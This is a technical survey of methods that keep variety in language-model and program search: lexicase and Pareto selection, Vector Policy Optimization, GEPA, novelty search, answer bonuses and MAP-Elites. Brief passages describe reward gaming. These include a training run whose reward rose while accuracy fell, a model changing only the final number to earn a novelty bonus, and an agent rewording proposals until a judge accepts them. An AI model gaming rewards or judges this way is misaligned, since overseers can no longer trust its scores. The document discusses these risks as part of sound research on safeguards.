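In a rewriting loop, sharing can be used to choose which program the model rewrites next. With six equally good programs of type A and one of type B, random choice picks B 14% of the time, and sharing picks it half the time. Deterministic crowding is simpler because each rewritten program competes only with the one it came from. But a language model can rewrite a program into a different method, and if the new method scores higher, the old one is lost. Comparing the new program with its nearest neighbour instead would prevent that, but this requires a distance measure.

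Another way to create niches, without training, is to prompt each copy of a model to work differently. Hedayatian and colleagues gave the untrained models five style instructions, which asked for code, lists or extra checking. The models' styles changed only slightly. Pass@1 fell from 32.0% to about 27% for Qwen3 and from 23.3% to between 16% and 19% for Granite, and pass@40 did not improve for either. Asking for different mathematical approaches would be a fairer test of whether prompting can widen a search.

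## Specialists: selecting on many criteria instead of one score

Most niche methods need a distance measure, and a poor one rewards candidates that merely reword existing ones. Another way to keep variety is to consider each of a candidate's results separately instead of adding them into one score. A program that passes a test every other program fails can then be kept for that reason alone, without measuring how much it resembles the others.

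### Pareto dominance and lexicase selection

One candidate Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates.

| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| C | fail | fail | fail | pass | 1 |

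Here A dominates B, but A and C do not dominate each other, so the front consists of A and C.

Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, picks a parent by going through the tests in random order. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first test, then the best of those on the second, and so on until one is left. If several remain after the last test, it picks one of them at random.

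Suppose the order is 2, 4, 1, 3. Test 2 removes C. A and B both fail test 4 and pass test 1, so neither test separates them, and test 3 removes B. If test 4 comes first, C wins immediately. *Probabilistic Lexicase Selection* (2023) points out that the random order gives every test a chance to come first. C therefore becomes the parent a quarter of the time despite having the lowest total. A wins the rest of the time, and B never wins, although its total is twice C's. A tournament between two random programs would pick B 33% of the time and C 11%.

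This protection does not depend on how many copies of an individual the population contains. In a population with 98 copies of A, one B and one C, lexicase still picks C a quarter of the time, while a tournament of two picks it once in 10,000 selections.

Lexicase can also pass over a good compromise. *A probabilistic and multi-objective analysis of lexicase selection and epsilon-lexicase selection* (La Cava, Helmuth and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with five programs and their errors on four cases. Lexicase picks the program with the worst average error as a parent 21% of the time, compared with 4% for a tournament of two. Another program ties for the best average and no program dominates it, but lexicase never picks it because some rival always beats it on the next case. The paper also proves that lexicase selects only from the boundaries of the Pareto front.

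That strictness is useful when there are many criteria. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) shows that with $m$ independent criteria and no ties, one of two random solutions dominates the other with probability $1/2^{m-1}$. For 20 criteria that is about one in 524,000. On the paper's test problems, under 5% of all solutions were non-dominated with two criteria, about half with seven and over 99% with 20. Keeping every non-dominated candidate would therefore discard almost none of them when there are 20 criteria. The effect is weaker when criteria tend to rise and fall together, and a program that passes every test still dominates all those that don't.

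### Evidence that specialists matter

Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, tested whether lexicase works because it picks candidates with poor total scores. They evolved programs for eight introductory programming exercises and, before each round of selection, removed the candidates with the worst total error. On all eight problems, lexicase found fewer solutions as they removed more candidates. Tournament selection showed this pattern on none of them. Without the removal, lexicase took 7.9% of its parents from the worse half of the population and tournaments took 3.3%, so a small share of specialist parents seems to have had a large effect. On one problem, removing poor candidates made the population more varied but still reduced the number of solutions, which suggests that the specialists themselves mattered, not just variety.

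Lexicase needs a change when errors are continuous, because exact ties are rare and the first case usually leaves only one candidate. Epsilon-lexicase therefore keeps every candidate whose error is close enough to the best, but it may not be worth the extra computation. *Was Tournament Selection All We Ever Needed?* (Geiger, Briesch and colleagues, 2025) compared it with tournament selection on seven problems that involve fitting formulas to data. Tournaments that used a fresh random tenth of the cases each generation did about as well and ran considerably faster. They also kept the population more varied than ordinary tournaments did, perhaps because each sample favours different specialists. Lexicase has its best record outside formula fitting, though, so the result may not extend to programs with pass-or-fail tests.

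### Vector Policy Optimization

In May 2026, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning with Vector Policy Optimization (VPO). Many rewards are the sum of several parts, such as the results of individual unit tests. VPO keeps these parts separate, as a vector $r(x,y)$ for answer $y$ to question $x$.

For each question, the model writes a set $S$ of $m$ answers one after another in a single rollout (one run of sampled text), so it can see its earlier answers while writing the next. The training program then draws 100 random weightings $w$ of the reward's parts. Each weighting is a list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1, and all such lists are equally likely. Under each weighting, the set scores as much as its best answer, and its reward is the average of these scores, an estimate of

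$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y \in S} w^\top r(x,y)\Big]$$

The rest is GRPO, except that it compares whole sets of answers, eight per question, under the same weightings.

Suppose the reward has two parts and the model can write three different answers, two specialists that score (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a generalist that scores (0.6, 0.6). With equal weights, the generalist gets 0.6 and each specialist gets 0.5, so ordinary training favours the generalist. Under VPO, a set of three copies of the generalist scores 0.6, the two specialists together score 0.75, and all three different answers together score 0.76.

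Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove which answers the best set contains. They call an answer supported if it is the single best answer under some weighting. The generalist is supported because it wins whenever both weights are between 0.4 and 0.6. An answer scoring (0.49, 0.49) is not supported, even though neither specialist dominates it, because one of the specialists always gets at least 0.5. If the set has room for all the supported answers, the best set contains every one of them, and so includes a best answer for any weighting. If it has less room, any best set consists of $m$ answers with different reward vectors, and at least one best set contains only supported answers. The proof works because adding a missing supported answer raises the maximum under the weightings where it wins and lowers it nowhere.

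If the set is too small, however, the best set can leave out the answer that users need. With $m = 2$ in the example, the two specialists earn 0.75, while the generalist and one specialist earn 0.68. The best pair excludes the generalist, even though it is the best answer under equal weights. The experiments could have had the same problem, since they used three answers for rewards with four or five parts. Weighted sums also undervalue some compromises. If a task fails unless both parts reach 0.4, the (0.49, 0.49) answer succeeds and both specialists fail.

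### What VPO gained, and from which ingredient

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on four tasks: collecting items in a maze where no route can get them all, answering multi-step questions from 20 paragraphs (MuSiQue), identifying five linked entities (EUREQA), and calling software tools (ToolRL). They measured best@k, the expected score of the best of $k$ answers, using the fixed weighting that GRPO had trained on.

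Three of the baselines each contain part of VPO. One draws random weightings but generates one answer per rollout. Multi-RLVR generates three answers per rollout and sums their scores under the fixed weighting. Max@k rewards the best of several separately sampled answers, also under the fixed weighting. Each table cell gives best@3 / best@30.

| Method | Maze (4B) | MuSiQue (1.7B) | EUREQA (8B) | ToolRL (1.7B) |
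|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.341 / 0.714 | 0.310 / 0.423 | 0.081 / 0.153 | 0.112 / 0.123 |
| GRPO | 0.432 / 0.432 | 0.711 / 0.728 | 0.212 / 0.236 | 0.921 / 0.925 |
| Random weightings | 0.414 / 0.432 | 0.712 / 0.728 | 0.216 / 0.237 | 0.902 / 0.907 |
| Multi-RLVR | 0.420 / 0.436 | 0.599 / 0.633 | 0.210 / 0.267 | 0.861 / 0.905 |
| Max@k | 0.526 / 0.577 | 0.757 / 0.802 | 0.206 / 0.237 | 0.940 / 0.954 |
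| VPO | 0.512 / 0.593 | 0.742 / 0.832 | 0.213 / 0.279 | 0.897 / 0.952 |

VPO beat GRPO at $k=30$ on every task. Random weightings alone gave almost no benefit, probably because the model is not given the weighting and can only optimize for the average one.

But most of VPO's gain over GRPO does not require random weightings. Max@k alone achieves 90% of it on the maze, about 70% on MuSiQue and all of it on ToolRL, and Multi-RLVR achieves about 70% on EUREQA. VPO beat the best baseline on each task by 0.012 to 0.030, except on ToolRL, where it trailed by 0.002. Each method was trained only once per task. The comparison also lacks the obvious baseline of writing three answers in one rollout and rewarding the best under the fixed weighting, so we can't tell how much the random weightings add.

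Training reduced coverage on the mazes, though VPO lost less than GRPO. The untrained model reached 0.714 with 30 attempts, well above every trained model.

VPO's answers did differ in more useful ways. Among 30 answers to a MuSiQue question, GRPO produced an average of 1.3 different reward vectors, and VPO produced 3.3. The untrained model produced 4.0, but only 0.9 of them reached half the maximum score, compared with 1.1 for GRPO and 2.4 for VPO. Raising the temperature did not give GRPO the same benefit. In separate runs on MuSiQue, GRPO's best@30 peaked at 0.788, while VPO scored at least 0.847 at every temperature. Tripling GRPO's rollouts raised its best@3 from 0.741 to 0.763, still below VPO's 0.779.

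For code, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with each test case as a separate part of the reward. On 279 newer problems from LiveCodeBench, a competitive-programming benchmark, GRPO had the higher pass@1, but VPO overtook it as $k$ grew. They then ran both models in OpenEvolve, an open-source program-search loop, for 200 iterations on 32 problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. The VPO model kept finding new solutions, while the GRPO model stalled early.

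The VPO model started that search with better programs. On these 32 problems, its best program in 30 attempts passed 44% of the tests on average, against 26% for GRPO. Specialists are supposed to help in this way, but the result doesn't show whether the search gained from their variety or just from a higher starting score.

### Selecting prompts instead of training weights

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to prompts, without changing the model's weights. Each candidate is a set of instructions for a language-model system, and each validation example is a separate criterion. GEPA keeps the prompts that score best on at least one example and removes any that another prompt dominates. It then picks a parent from the remaining prompts, each with probability proportional to the number of examples on which that prompt scores best. Applied to programs A, B and C,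 this rule gives A a 75% chance of selection, B 0% and C 25%, the same as lexicase.

A language model reads the evaluator's written feedback and a record of the parent prompt's attempts, then revises the prompt. If the revision beats its parent on a small batch of examples, it joins the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average score.

To test the selection rule, Agrawal and colleagues changed only that part of the method and ran each version with Qwen3 8B.

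| Which prompts become parents | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 42.33 | 36.90 | 35.33 | 80.82 | – |
| The best on average | 58.33 | 30.44 | 45.33 | 85.45 | +6.05 |
| The top four on average | 57.33 | 36.39 | 41.00 | 81.08 | +5.11 |
| The best on some example | 62.33 | 38.61 | 52.33 | 91.85 | +12.44 |

Keeping four prompts instead of one did not help, so GEPA's advantage came from how it chose prompts rather than from a larger pool. This result is better evidence for selecting specialists than GEPA's widely cited win over GRPO, because GEPA also learns from written feedback that GRPO never receives. In that comparison, GEPA gained an average of 9.62 points on six tasks against GRPO's 3.68, with far fewer rollouts.

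A later independent test was less favourable to GEPA. *Beneath the Surface* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GEPA and three other methods to improve the instructions and code around agents running GPT-5.4. In four settings, GEPA changed average success by +0.8, −0.8, +2.7 and −1.8 points. The highest-scoring agent's descendants did not improve the most in any of the paper's four pools, which supports GEPA's premise that the top scorer is a poor default parent. But the selection rules examined, including GEPA's, picked the most improvable parent less often than chance on banking tasks and more than twice as often as chance on coding tasks.

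### Using the specialists later

A specialist is valuable only if a later step can select it for the right problem or combine it with others. Selection works when an evaluator is available at test time, as with unit tests, and best@k assumes that the evaluator always picks the best answer. GEPA returns a single prompt, so there are no specialists to choose from at test time. In one of the banking settings, its final agent solved ten tasks that the original agent never had, but failed six that the original had solved. Together, the two agents solved 63 of the 97 tasks, compared with 57 for the final agent alone, though using both takes twice as many attempts.

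Combining specialists is harder. A full solution to the four-test problem needs the abilities of both A and C, but joining them requires knowing which program to use for each input. Helmuth and colleagues leave open how specialist parents lead to general solutions. Agrawal and colleagues tried a merge step that takes the best-developed parts from two lines of prompts. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 65.22 to 66.36 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.85 to 52.40. They suspect the merge came too early, since merging helps only after the two lines contain different lessons.

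### When the reward has no useful parts

Selecting on many criteria also helps only if different answers score best on different criteria. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried VPO on general chat prompts, using five quality ratings from a reward model as the criteria. The ratings of VPO's answers were almost interchangeable, with an average correlation of 0.95. VPO's single-answer score was 0.700, the same as the untrained model's, while GRPO reached 0.741. With 50 answers, VPO had nearly caught up with GRPO. *optimize_anything* (2026) extends GEPA's rule from examples to separate measures of quality, which could include a safety check.

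If answers are graded only as right or wrong, there is only one criterion. All correct answers tie, so lexicase picks among them at random, and a common strategy is still picked more often than a rare one. In this case, VPO rewards a set for containing at least one correct answer, so a set with one correct answer and two wrong ones earns as much as a set of three correct answers that use different strategies.

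The same thing happens with many tests once the model can pass them all, because fully correct answers have identical reward vectors. VPO then does nothing to preserve a second strategy.

Right-or-wrong scores are less of a limitation when each candidate answers many questions. A prompt or a whole model tested on 100 questions can be judged on 100 separate criteria, so selection can keep the only candidate that solves question 73. The main danger is luck. If 20 prompts each get one try at a hard question and each has a 5% chance of solving it, at least one will probably succeed and be kept as the specialist for that question. The search therefore has to repeat the test before relying on the result.

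## Novelty: rewarding what has not been seen before

Niche methods and lexicase selection still rely on the task's score, so they can fail when the fitness function is deceptive, meaning that following its improvements leads the search away from the best solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart seems like progress but tightens the trap, and the way out is to push them together first. Pushing is a stepping stone, a move that is not useful in itself but leads to the solution.

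*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) describes a case from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved images by picking the ones they liked. Users arrived at a picture of a skull in 74 generations without aiming for one. When the researchers made that skull the target, none of 20 automated runs reproduced it within 30,000 generations, probably because the images leading to it did not look like skulls. The comparison is a little unfair because the users had not been asked to produce that particular picture.

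### The novelty score

Novelty search replaces fitness with a measure of how unusual a candidate's behaviour is:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big(b(x), b(y_i)\big)$$

Here $b(x)$ is the behaviour descriptor and $d$ is a distance. The $y_i$ are the $k$ candidates that behave most like $x$, drawn from the current population and an archive of past candidates. Lehman and Stanley archive a candidate if its novelty exceeds a threshold. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, instead archive each candidate with a fixed probability. The search uses the objective only to check whether any candidate has solved the task.

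Suppose a robot starts at position 0 in a corridor and the goal is at 10. A wall at 8 blocks the way, and the only route around it starts at −6. The descriptor is the robot's stopping point, $k$ is 2, and the archive contains the earlier stopping points 7 and 0.

| Robot | Stops at | Distance to goal | Two nearest stopping points | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 7, 7 | 1.0 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 7, 8 | 0.5 |
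| C | 6 | 4 | 7, 7 | 1.0 |
| D | −2 | 12 | 0, 6 | 5.0 |

A search that rewards closeness to the goal favours A, which is stuck at the wall, while novelty search temporarily favours D, the robot farthest from the goal. If three robots stop at −2 in the next generation, each has the other two as its nearest neighbours, so their novelty is zero. A robot that reaches −4 then scores 2, and the search moves on towards the opening. The archive prevents robots from scoring highly by returning to places the population has left.

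### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot sensed nearby walls and the direction of the goal. Fitness was the robot's closeness to the goal at the end of the run, and the descriptor was its final position. Dead ends near the goal made this fitness deceptive. Lehman and Stanley changed only the score between runs of the same evolutionary algorithm, and used random scores as a control.

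*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) added two harder mazes and a method called surprise search. The method groups the points where each generation's robots stop into clusters, uses the clusters' last two positions to predict their next ones, and rewards robots that stop far from the predicted positions.

| Maze | Runs per method | Solved with fitness | Random scores | Novelty | Surprise |
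|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium (Lehman and Stanley) | 40 | 40 | 21 | 40 | – |
| Hard (Lehman and Stanley) | 40 | 3 | 4 | 39 | – |
| Hard, two outer walls removed (Lehman and Stanley) | 100 | 2 | – | 5 | – |
| Very hard (Gravina and colleagues) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 99 |
| Extremely hard (Gravina and colleagues) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 48 | 67 |

On the hard maze, fitness was no more useful than random scores. Novelty search solved it in 35,109 evaluations on average when it succeeded.

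But the researchers designed these mazes to be deceptive. Gravina and colleagues also generated 60 random mazes and ran each method 50 times on each maze. Novelty search succeeded more often than fitness in 40% of the mazes and less often in 15%, so the choice made no difference in almost half of them. Surprise search beat novelty search in 40% of the mazes and lost in 8%. That comparison is fairer than the one on the hand-made mazes, where the researchers tuned both methods to each maze but tried about two dozen settings for surprise search and only six for novelty search.

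A maze without outer walls shows how novelty search can keep exploring without making progress. In a closed maze, a robot has to learn to avoid walls to reach new places. Without the outer walls, it can keep finding new places in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. Meyerson and Miikkulainen describe this as a general problem in large behaviour spaces, where novelty search can mostly explore regions that don't lead to a solution.

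A large descriptor did not in itself harm the search, however. When Lehman and Stanley recorded the robot's position 200 times per run, giving a descriptor of 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly. A coarse descriptor with only 16 possible values made the search about three times slower. Using fitness as the descriptor was much worse. Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded, because robots in distant parts of the maze get the same descriptor if they are equally far from the goal.

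### Are the rewards deceptive?

The argument for using novelty with reasoning models has three premises: rewards on hard problems are deceptive or absent, novelty leads to stepping stones, and the search has enough compute to follow indirect paths.

Rewards are often absent. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, point out that a reward for the final answer arrives only at the last token, and that under GRPO a group in which every answer is wrong gives no signal. But an absent reward is not deceptive. On a single question with a right-or-wrong reward, only the correct answer can increase the reward, so the reward cannot lead the search towards a wrong answer.

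Partial credit can mislead an evolutionary search. A program that hard-codes three outputs passes three of ten tests, while a sound algorithm with an off-by-one error may pass none. Selecting programs by the number of tests they pass would discard the sound algorithm, even though it is one edit away from a full solution.

Training can also be deceptive across questions. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared all the answers sampled during GRPO training with the same number of samples from the untrained model. GRPO solved training questions faster at first, but the untrained model eventually solved more of them. GRPO also produced fewer distinct answers on questions it had not yet solved, although those questions had given it no reward to learn from. Improving on some questions had reduced the variety of answers on others, which is the best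 evidence for the premise.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that rewarding the final answer favours guessing and checking over derivation. If so, training could neglect derivation, which is needed for problems where guesses are hard to check. The paper leaves the training experiment that would test this to later work.

### Does novelty lead to stepping stones?

Stopping at −4 in the corridor brings a robot closer to the opening, but a model that answers 41 is no closer to the correct answer of 42. An unusual wrong answer is useful only if the reasoning behind it contains something a correct solution needs.

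Partial solutions are more plausible stepping stones than wrong answers. When every answer in a group is wrong, *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) restarts the model from one of its own unfinished attempts. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, but one in ten of its opening passages leads to success 10% of the time and the rest never do. Restarting from the good opening makes success ten times as likely, but recognising that opening is hard. *ExTra* chooses the one that the model wrote with the lowest average entropy, which measures confidence, not novelty. Across 600 openings, this entropy had a rank correlation of only −0.23 with later success. The test used problems that the model could sometimes solve, which may not represent those where every attempt fails.

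In a rewriting loop, an unusual program can be a stepping stone because later programs descend from it, but the evidence for this so far is not encouraging. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) examined agents working on machine-learning tasks, including 92 attempts that ranked in the top fifth for novelty and the bottom fifth for impact. The agents tended to refine such approaches rather than abandon them, but refinement had no measurable effect, and the median change in impact was zero. This is a poor result because attempts chosen for their low impact should have improved somewhat by chance alone. However, the test covered only one round of refinement, and an unusual idea may need many.

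### Is the budget large enough?

Novelty search needed about 35,000 evaluations to solve one hard maze. The main training run in *ExTra* generated about 816,000 answers, enough for about 23 such mazes at that rate. Reasoning models train on thousands of questions, so running novelty search from scratch on each one would require too many generated answers.

But a pretrained model already proposes mostly sensible answers. Song and colleagues found that even a large number of samples from the base model contained fewer than 50 distinct final answers per question on average, which is few enough for a search to work through.

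Hamm and Ajanovic (2026), in *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning*, borrow a rule from classical planning that keeps a state only if it contains a small combination of facts that no earlier state contained. They analysed the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. The full search tree had about 3,700 states on average, and the rule could prune 88% of them.

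The model's prior knowledge also limits the search, because a reward for novelty has no effect on a strategy that the model never samples. And although there are few final answers, the reasoning can be worded in endless ways, which makes written reasoning more like the maze without outer walls. DIVER's ever-longer responses were an example of this.

### Bonuses for rare answers

*Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) distinguishes pure novelty search from methods that add novelty to an objective. The training methods for reasoning models are of the added kind. Song and colleagues, for instance, add a bonus to the GRPO advantage based on how often the model has given the same final answer to that question:

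$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

where $N(x,a)$ is the number of times training has sampled answer $a$ to question $x$. The bonus comes from UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard exploration method that favours options with few trials. With it, the model solved more questions during training, but its test results did not improve consistently.

Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus led the model to repeat wrong answers too often. UCB assumes that each trial gives a noisy estimate, so repeating an option is informative. A mathematics checker gives the same verdict every time, so one trial of a wrong answer is enough. Song and colleagues therefore subtracted a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the adjusted bonus is positive if the model has given an answer fewer than four times and negative if it has given it more often. They switched the bonus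 off when every answer in the group was correct, because otherwise it would penalise the model for repeating the right answer.

They also tried a penalty based only on how many other answers in the current group are the same, regardless of history. The two rules can give different results, as in this group of eight wrong answers.

| Answer | Copies in the group | Times sampled before | History bonus minus 0.5 | Group penalty |
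|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 3 | 1 | +0.50 | −0.25 |
| 15 | 4 | 25 | −0.30 | −0.38 |
| 12 | 1 | 100 | −0.40 | 0 |

The history rule favours 18 because it is almost new. The group rule favours 12, which the model has already given 100 times, because no other answer in the group matches it.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with three random seeds per experiment. In most settings, the history bonus with the constant gave the best pass@k at every $k$ up to 32. The group penalty reached a similar peak but had better pass@k at large $k$ by the end of training. On unsolved questions, it produced an average of 5.4 distinct answers in a group of eight, compared with 4.8 for GRPO and 4.9 for the history bonus. On solved questions, all three methods produced about 2.3. Rewarding unique answers instead of penalising repeated ones did not meaningfully improve the results.

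Because these bonuses depend only on the final answer, they cannot protect a second correct strategy.

### New compared with what?

Rewarding novelty relative to all earlier answers encourages a search to keep finding new ones, while rewarding difference within the current group encourages it to spread out. A model can earn the first reward by giving the same rare answer eight times in one group, then switching to another. It can earn the second by giving the same eight different answers in every round, a weakness shared by group bonuses such as SetPO's. Novelty relative to history matters more for finding a first correct answer, while variety within a group matters more for a model that will answer each question many times after training.

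One control method in the maze study had no archive to serve as memory. It rewarded robots for stopping far from the current generation's clusters. It solved the hard maze in about 60 of 100 runs, compared with 93 for novelty search. It solved the very hard maze in 88 runs, compared with 85 for novelty search, and the extremely hard maze in 39, compared with 48. These results suggest that memory helped in the hard and extremely hard mazes, although the methods also differed in their use of clusters.

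Training can also compare answers with a fixed reference. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gives a bonus to correct answers whose reasoning is surprising to a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. The frozen copy provides a stable target but doesn't record what training has already found, so a solution can keep earning the bonus as long as it is more surprising than the other correct ones in its group. In small pilot runs, a plain entropy bonus worked about as well but was less stable, and methods that built entropy into the advantage performed worse than ordinary training.

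### Paying only for correct answers

A model could earn the rare-answer bonus by changing only the final number in its solution. Song and colleagues prevent this by leaving the final answer out of the update, so the bonus affects only the reasoning before it.

A more common safeguard, which DIVER also uses, is a correctness gate that gives the bonus only if the answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that needed one. Its reward included separate points for certain behaviours, and by step 1,302 the reward was still rising while accuracy fell. Those points were not for novelty, but any bonus that wrong answers can receive carries the same risk.

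Hu and colleagues use a gated novelty bonus. For an answer $y$ with embedding $z$, it is

$$r_{\text{int}}(y) = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}]\cdot\Big(1 - \max_{z' \in \Phi}\cos(z,z')\Big)$$

where $\Phi$ contains the embeddings of other answers in the group and of up to six recent correct answers to the same question. They multiply the bonus by a weight $\gamma$ and add it to the GRPO advantage. In tests with Qwen3-1.7B on six mathematics benchmarks, the choice of weight made a large difference.

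| Training | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1 | 66.4 |
| Restarts only ($\gamma = 0$) | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Restarts and novelty, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| Restarts and novelty, $\gamma = 1$ | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| Restarts and novelty, $\gamma = 5$ | 41.6 | 60.9 |

The bonus without restarts raised both measures by about four points over GRPO. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method gained only 1.0 point on pass@1 and 2.6 on pass@16.

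The last row shows that a gate is not enough if the bonus is too large. Suppose half the answers in a group are right, so a right answer has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. One method is always right and has a novelty of 0.05, and another is right 70% of the time and has a novelty of 0.5. With $\gamma = 1$, the average advantage including the bonus is 1.05 for the reliable method and 0.75 for the unusual one. With $\gamma = 5$, the averages are 1.25 and 2.15, so training favours the less accurate method even though wrong answers never receive a bonus.

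It is also unclear whether the bonus preserves different strategies. Measuring novelty with embeddings gave a pass@16 five points higher than counting unusual word sequences, and Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that embeddings capture different solution paths. But they did not count strategies, and Lee and colleagues found embedding distances unreliable for that purpose.

In the mazes, rewarding novel failures helped because some of them were stepping stones to a first solution. A gated bonus rewards only answers marked correct, so it can only spread probability among solutions the model already finds. Hu and colleagues therefore need restarts for questions where every answer is wrong. Any exploit that the evaluator marks as correct can also earn the bonus.

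### Judging what is interesting

Another way to keep novelty search from wandering is to have a person choose which of its new candidates look promising enough to develop. Woolley and Stanley tried this on the maze task, and it solved the mazes three to four times faster than novelty search alone. Language models can now take the person's place. Ishida and colleagues mention a 2026 replication of Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose the images.

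Hamm and Ajanovic ask a language model whether a new state is novel compared with a list of earlier ones, and they prune the state if the model answers no rather than yes. In their first tests they asked for a number instead, but the models could not reliably express differences in novelty as numbers. ShinkaEvolve, a program-search system, also filters programs for novelty.

A judge can filter candidates for novelty without changing the score that the search optimises. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents search for ways to reduce unwanted behaviour in language models, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In one experiment, an agent could train a model with its proposed method only if Claude Sonnet 5, with access to web search, rated the proposal above 60 for surprise. The filtered search found a better method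 than the unfiltered search for reducing sycophancy and an equally good one for reducing power seeking. This suggests that requiring novelty need not lower quality, though the evidence is only two comparisons. An agent could also resubmit rejected proposals without limit, so it could reword an ordinary idea until the judge accepted it.

Ishida and colleagues give their judge more power over what enters the archive. Any recommendation it labels novel is added without a comparison of quality. Only those it labels familiar have to beat their nearest neighbour on quality, so a weak recommendation wrongly labelled novel still gets in.

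## Archives: keeping the best solution of each kind

Novelty search keeps an archive of behaviours it has already produced, but does not try to improve them. Quality-diversity algorithms look for a collection of different solutions, each as good as possible for its kind. Pugh and Stanley, in *Quality Diversity*, contrast this with niche methods, which can hold several peaks but concentrate over time on the best-performing regions. A quality-diversity algorithm treats every niche as equally important, even one whose best possible solution is mediocre.

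### MAP-Elites

The standard quality-diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites. The user chooses a few features as the behaviour descriptor and divides each into ranges, which gives a grid of cells. Each cell holds at most one solution, its elite. After placing some random solutions in the grid, the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. Pick one of the stored elites at random.
2. Make a changed copy of it.
3. Measure the copy's score and its descriptor.
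4. Find the cell that matches the descriptor.
5. Store the copy if the cell is empty or the copy scores higher than the elite there. Otherwise discard it.

For example, *DEI* (2026) evolves programs that fight each other inside a simulated computer memory. One axis of its grid is a program's length multiplied by its average lifespan, and the other is the share of memory the program touches.

A smaller, two-by-three grid can sort programs for a coding task by whether they use a loop or recursion and by how much memory they need. Each program's score is the percentage of tests it passes.

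| Program | Parent | Method | Memory | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (random start) | Loop | Medium | 60 | Fills an empty cell |
| 2 | None (random start) | Recursion | High | 35 | Fills an empty cell |
| 3 | 1 | Loop | Medium | 75 | Replaces program 1 |
| 4 | 3 | Loop | Medium | 70 | Discarded |
| 5 | 2 | Loop | Low | 90 | Fills an empty cell |

The grid now looks like this:

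| | Low memory | Medium memory | High memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | Program 5 (90) | Program 3 (75) | Empty |
| Recursion | Empty | Empty | Program 2 (35) |

A list of the top three programs would have dropped program 2 when program 4 arrived, so program 2 could not have become the parent of program 5. MAP-Elites keeps program 2 and discards program 4, which scores twice as high, because program 4 competes only with program 3.

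An archive also differs from a replay buffer, which stores past answers for reuse in training. If nine out of ten answers use strategy A and the rest use strategy B, about nine out of ten entries in an ordinary buffer will use A, while an archive with one cell per strategy will hold one example of each.

In a niching population, a strategy can still disappear through bad luck, such as when restricted tournament selection compares a newcomer with a solution from the wrong niche. In MAP-Elites, only a better solution in the same cell can replace an elite. But some cells may stay empty, and we can't tell from an empty cell whether no solution of that kind exists or the search failed to find one.

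Keeping weak solutions can also help find the strongest one. In preliminary experiments, *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina, with 20 runs per method. MAP-Elites found better single networks than an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. Four randomly chosen elites often had ancestors in distant parts of the grid.

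### How many cells?

A grid with $r$ ranges for each of $d$ features has $r^d$ cells, so its size grows exponentially with the number of features. In *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm*, Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016) described a robot's path through a maze by points along it. When they used only the end point (two numbers) and divided each number into 71 ranges, the grid had 5,041 cells. With ten points (20 numbers), even two ranges per number gave 1,048,576 cells. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) calculates that for 50 numbers, an empty grid would need four petabytes of storage.

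Vassiliades and colleagues therefore fix the number of cells in advance. Their program scatters many random points over the descriptor space and groups them into $k$ clusters. Each cluster centre defines a Voronoi cell, and a new solution belongs to the cell with the nearest centre. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

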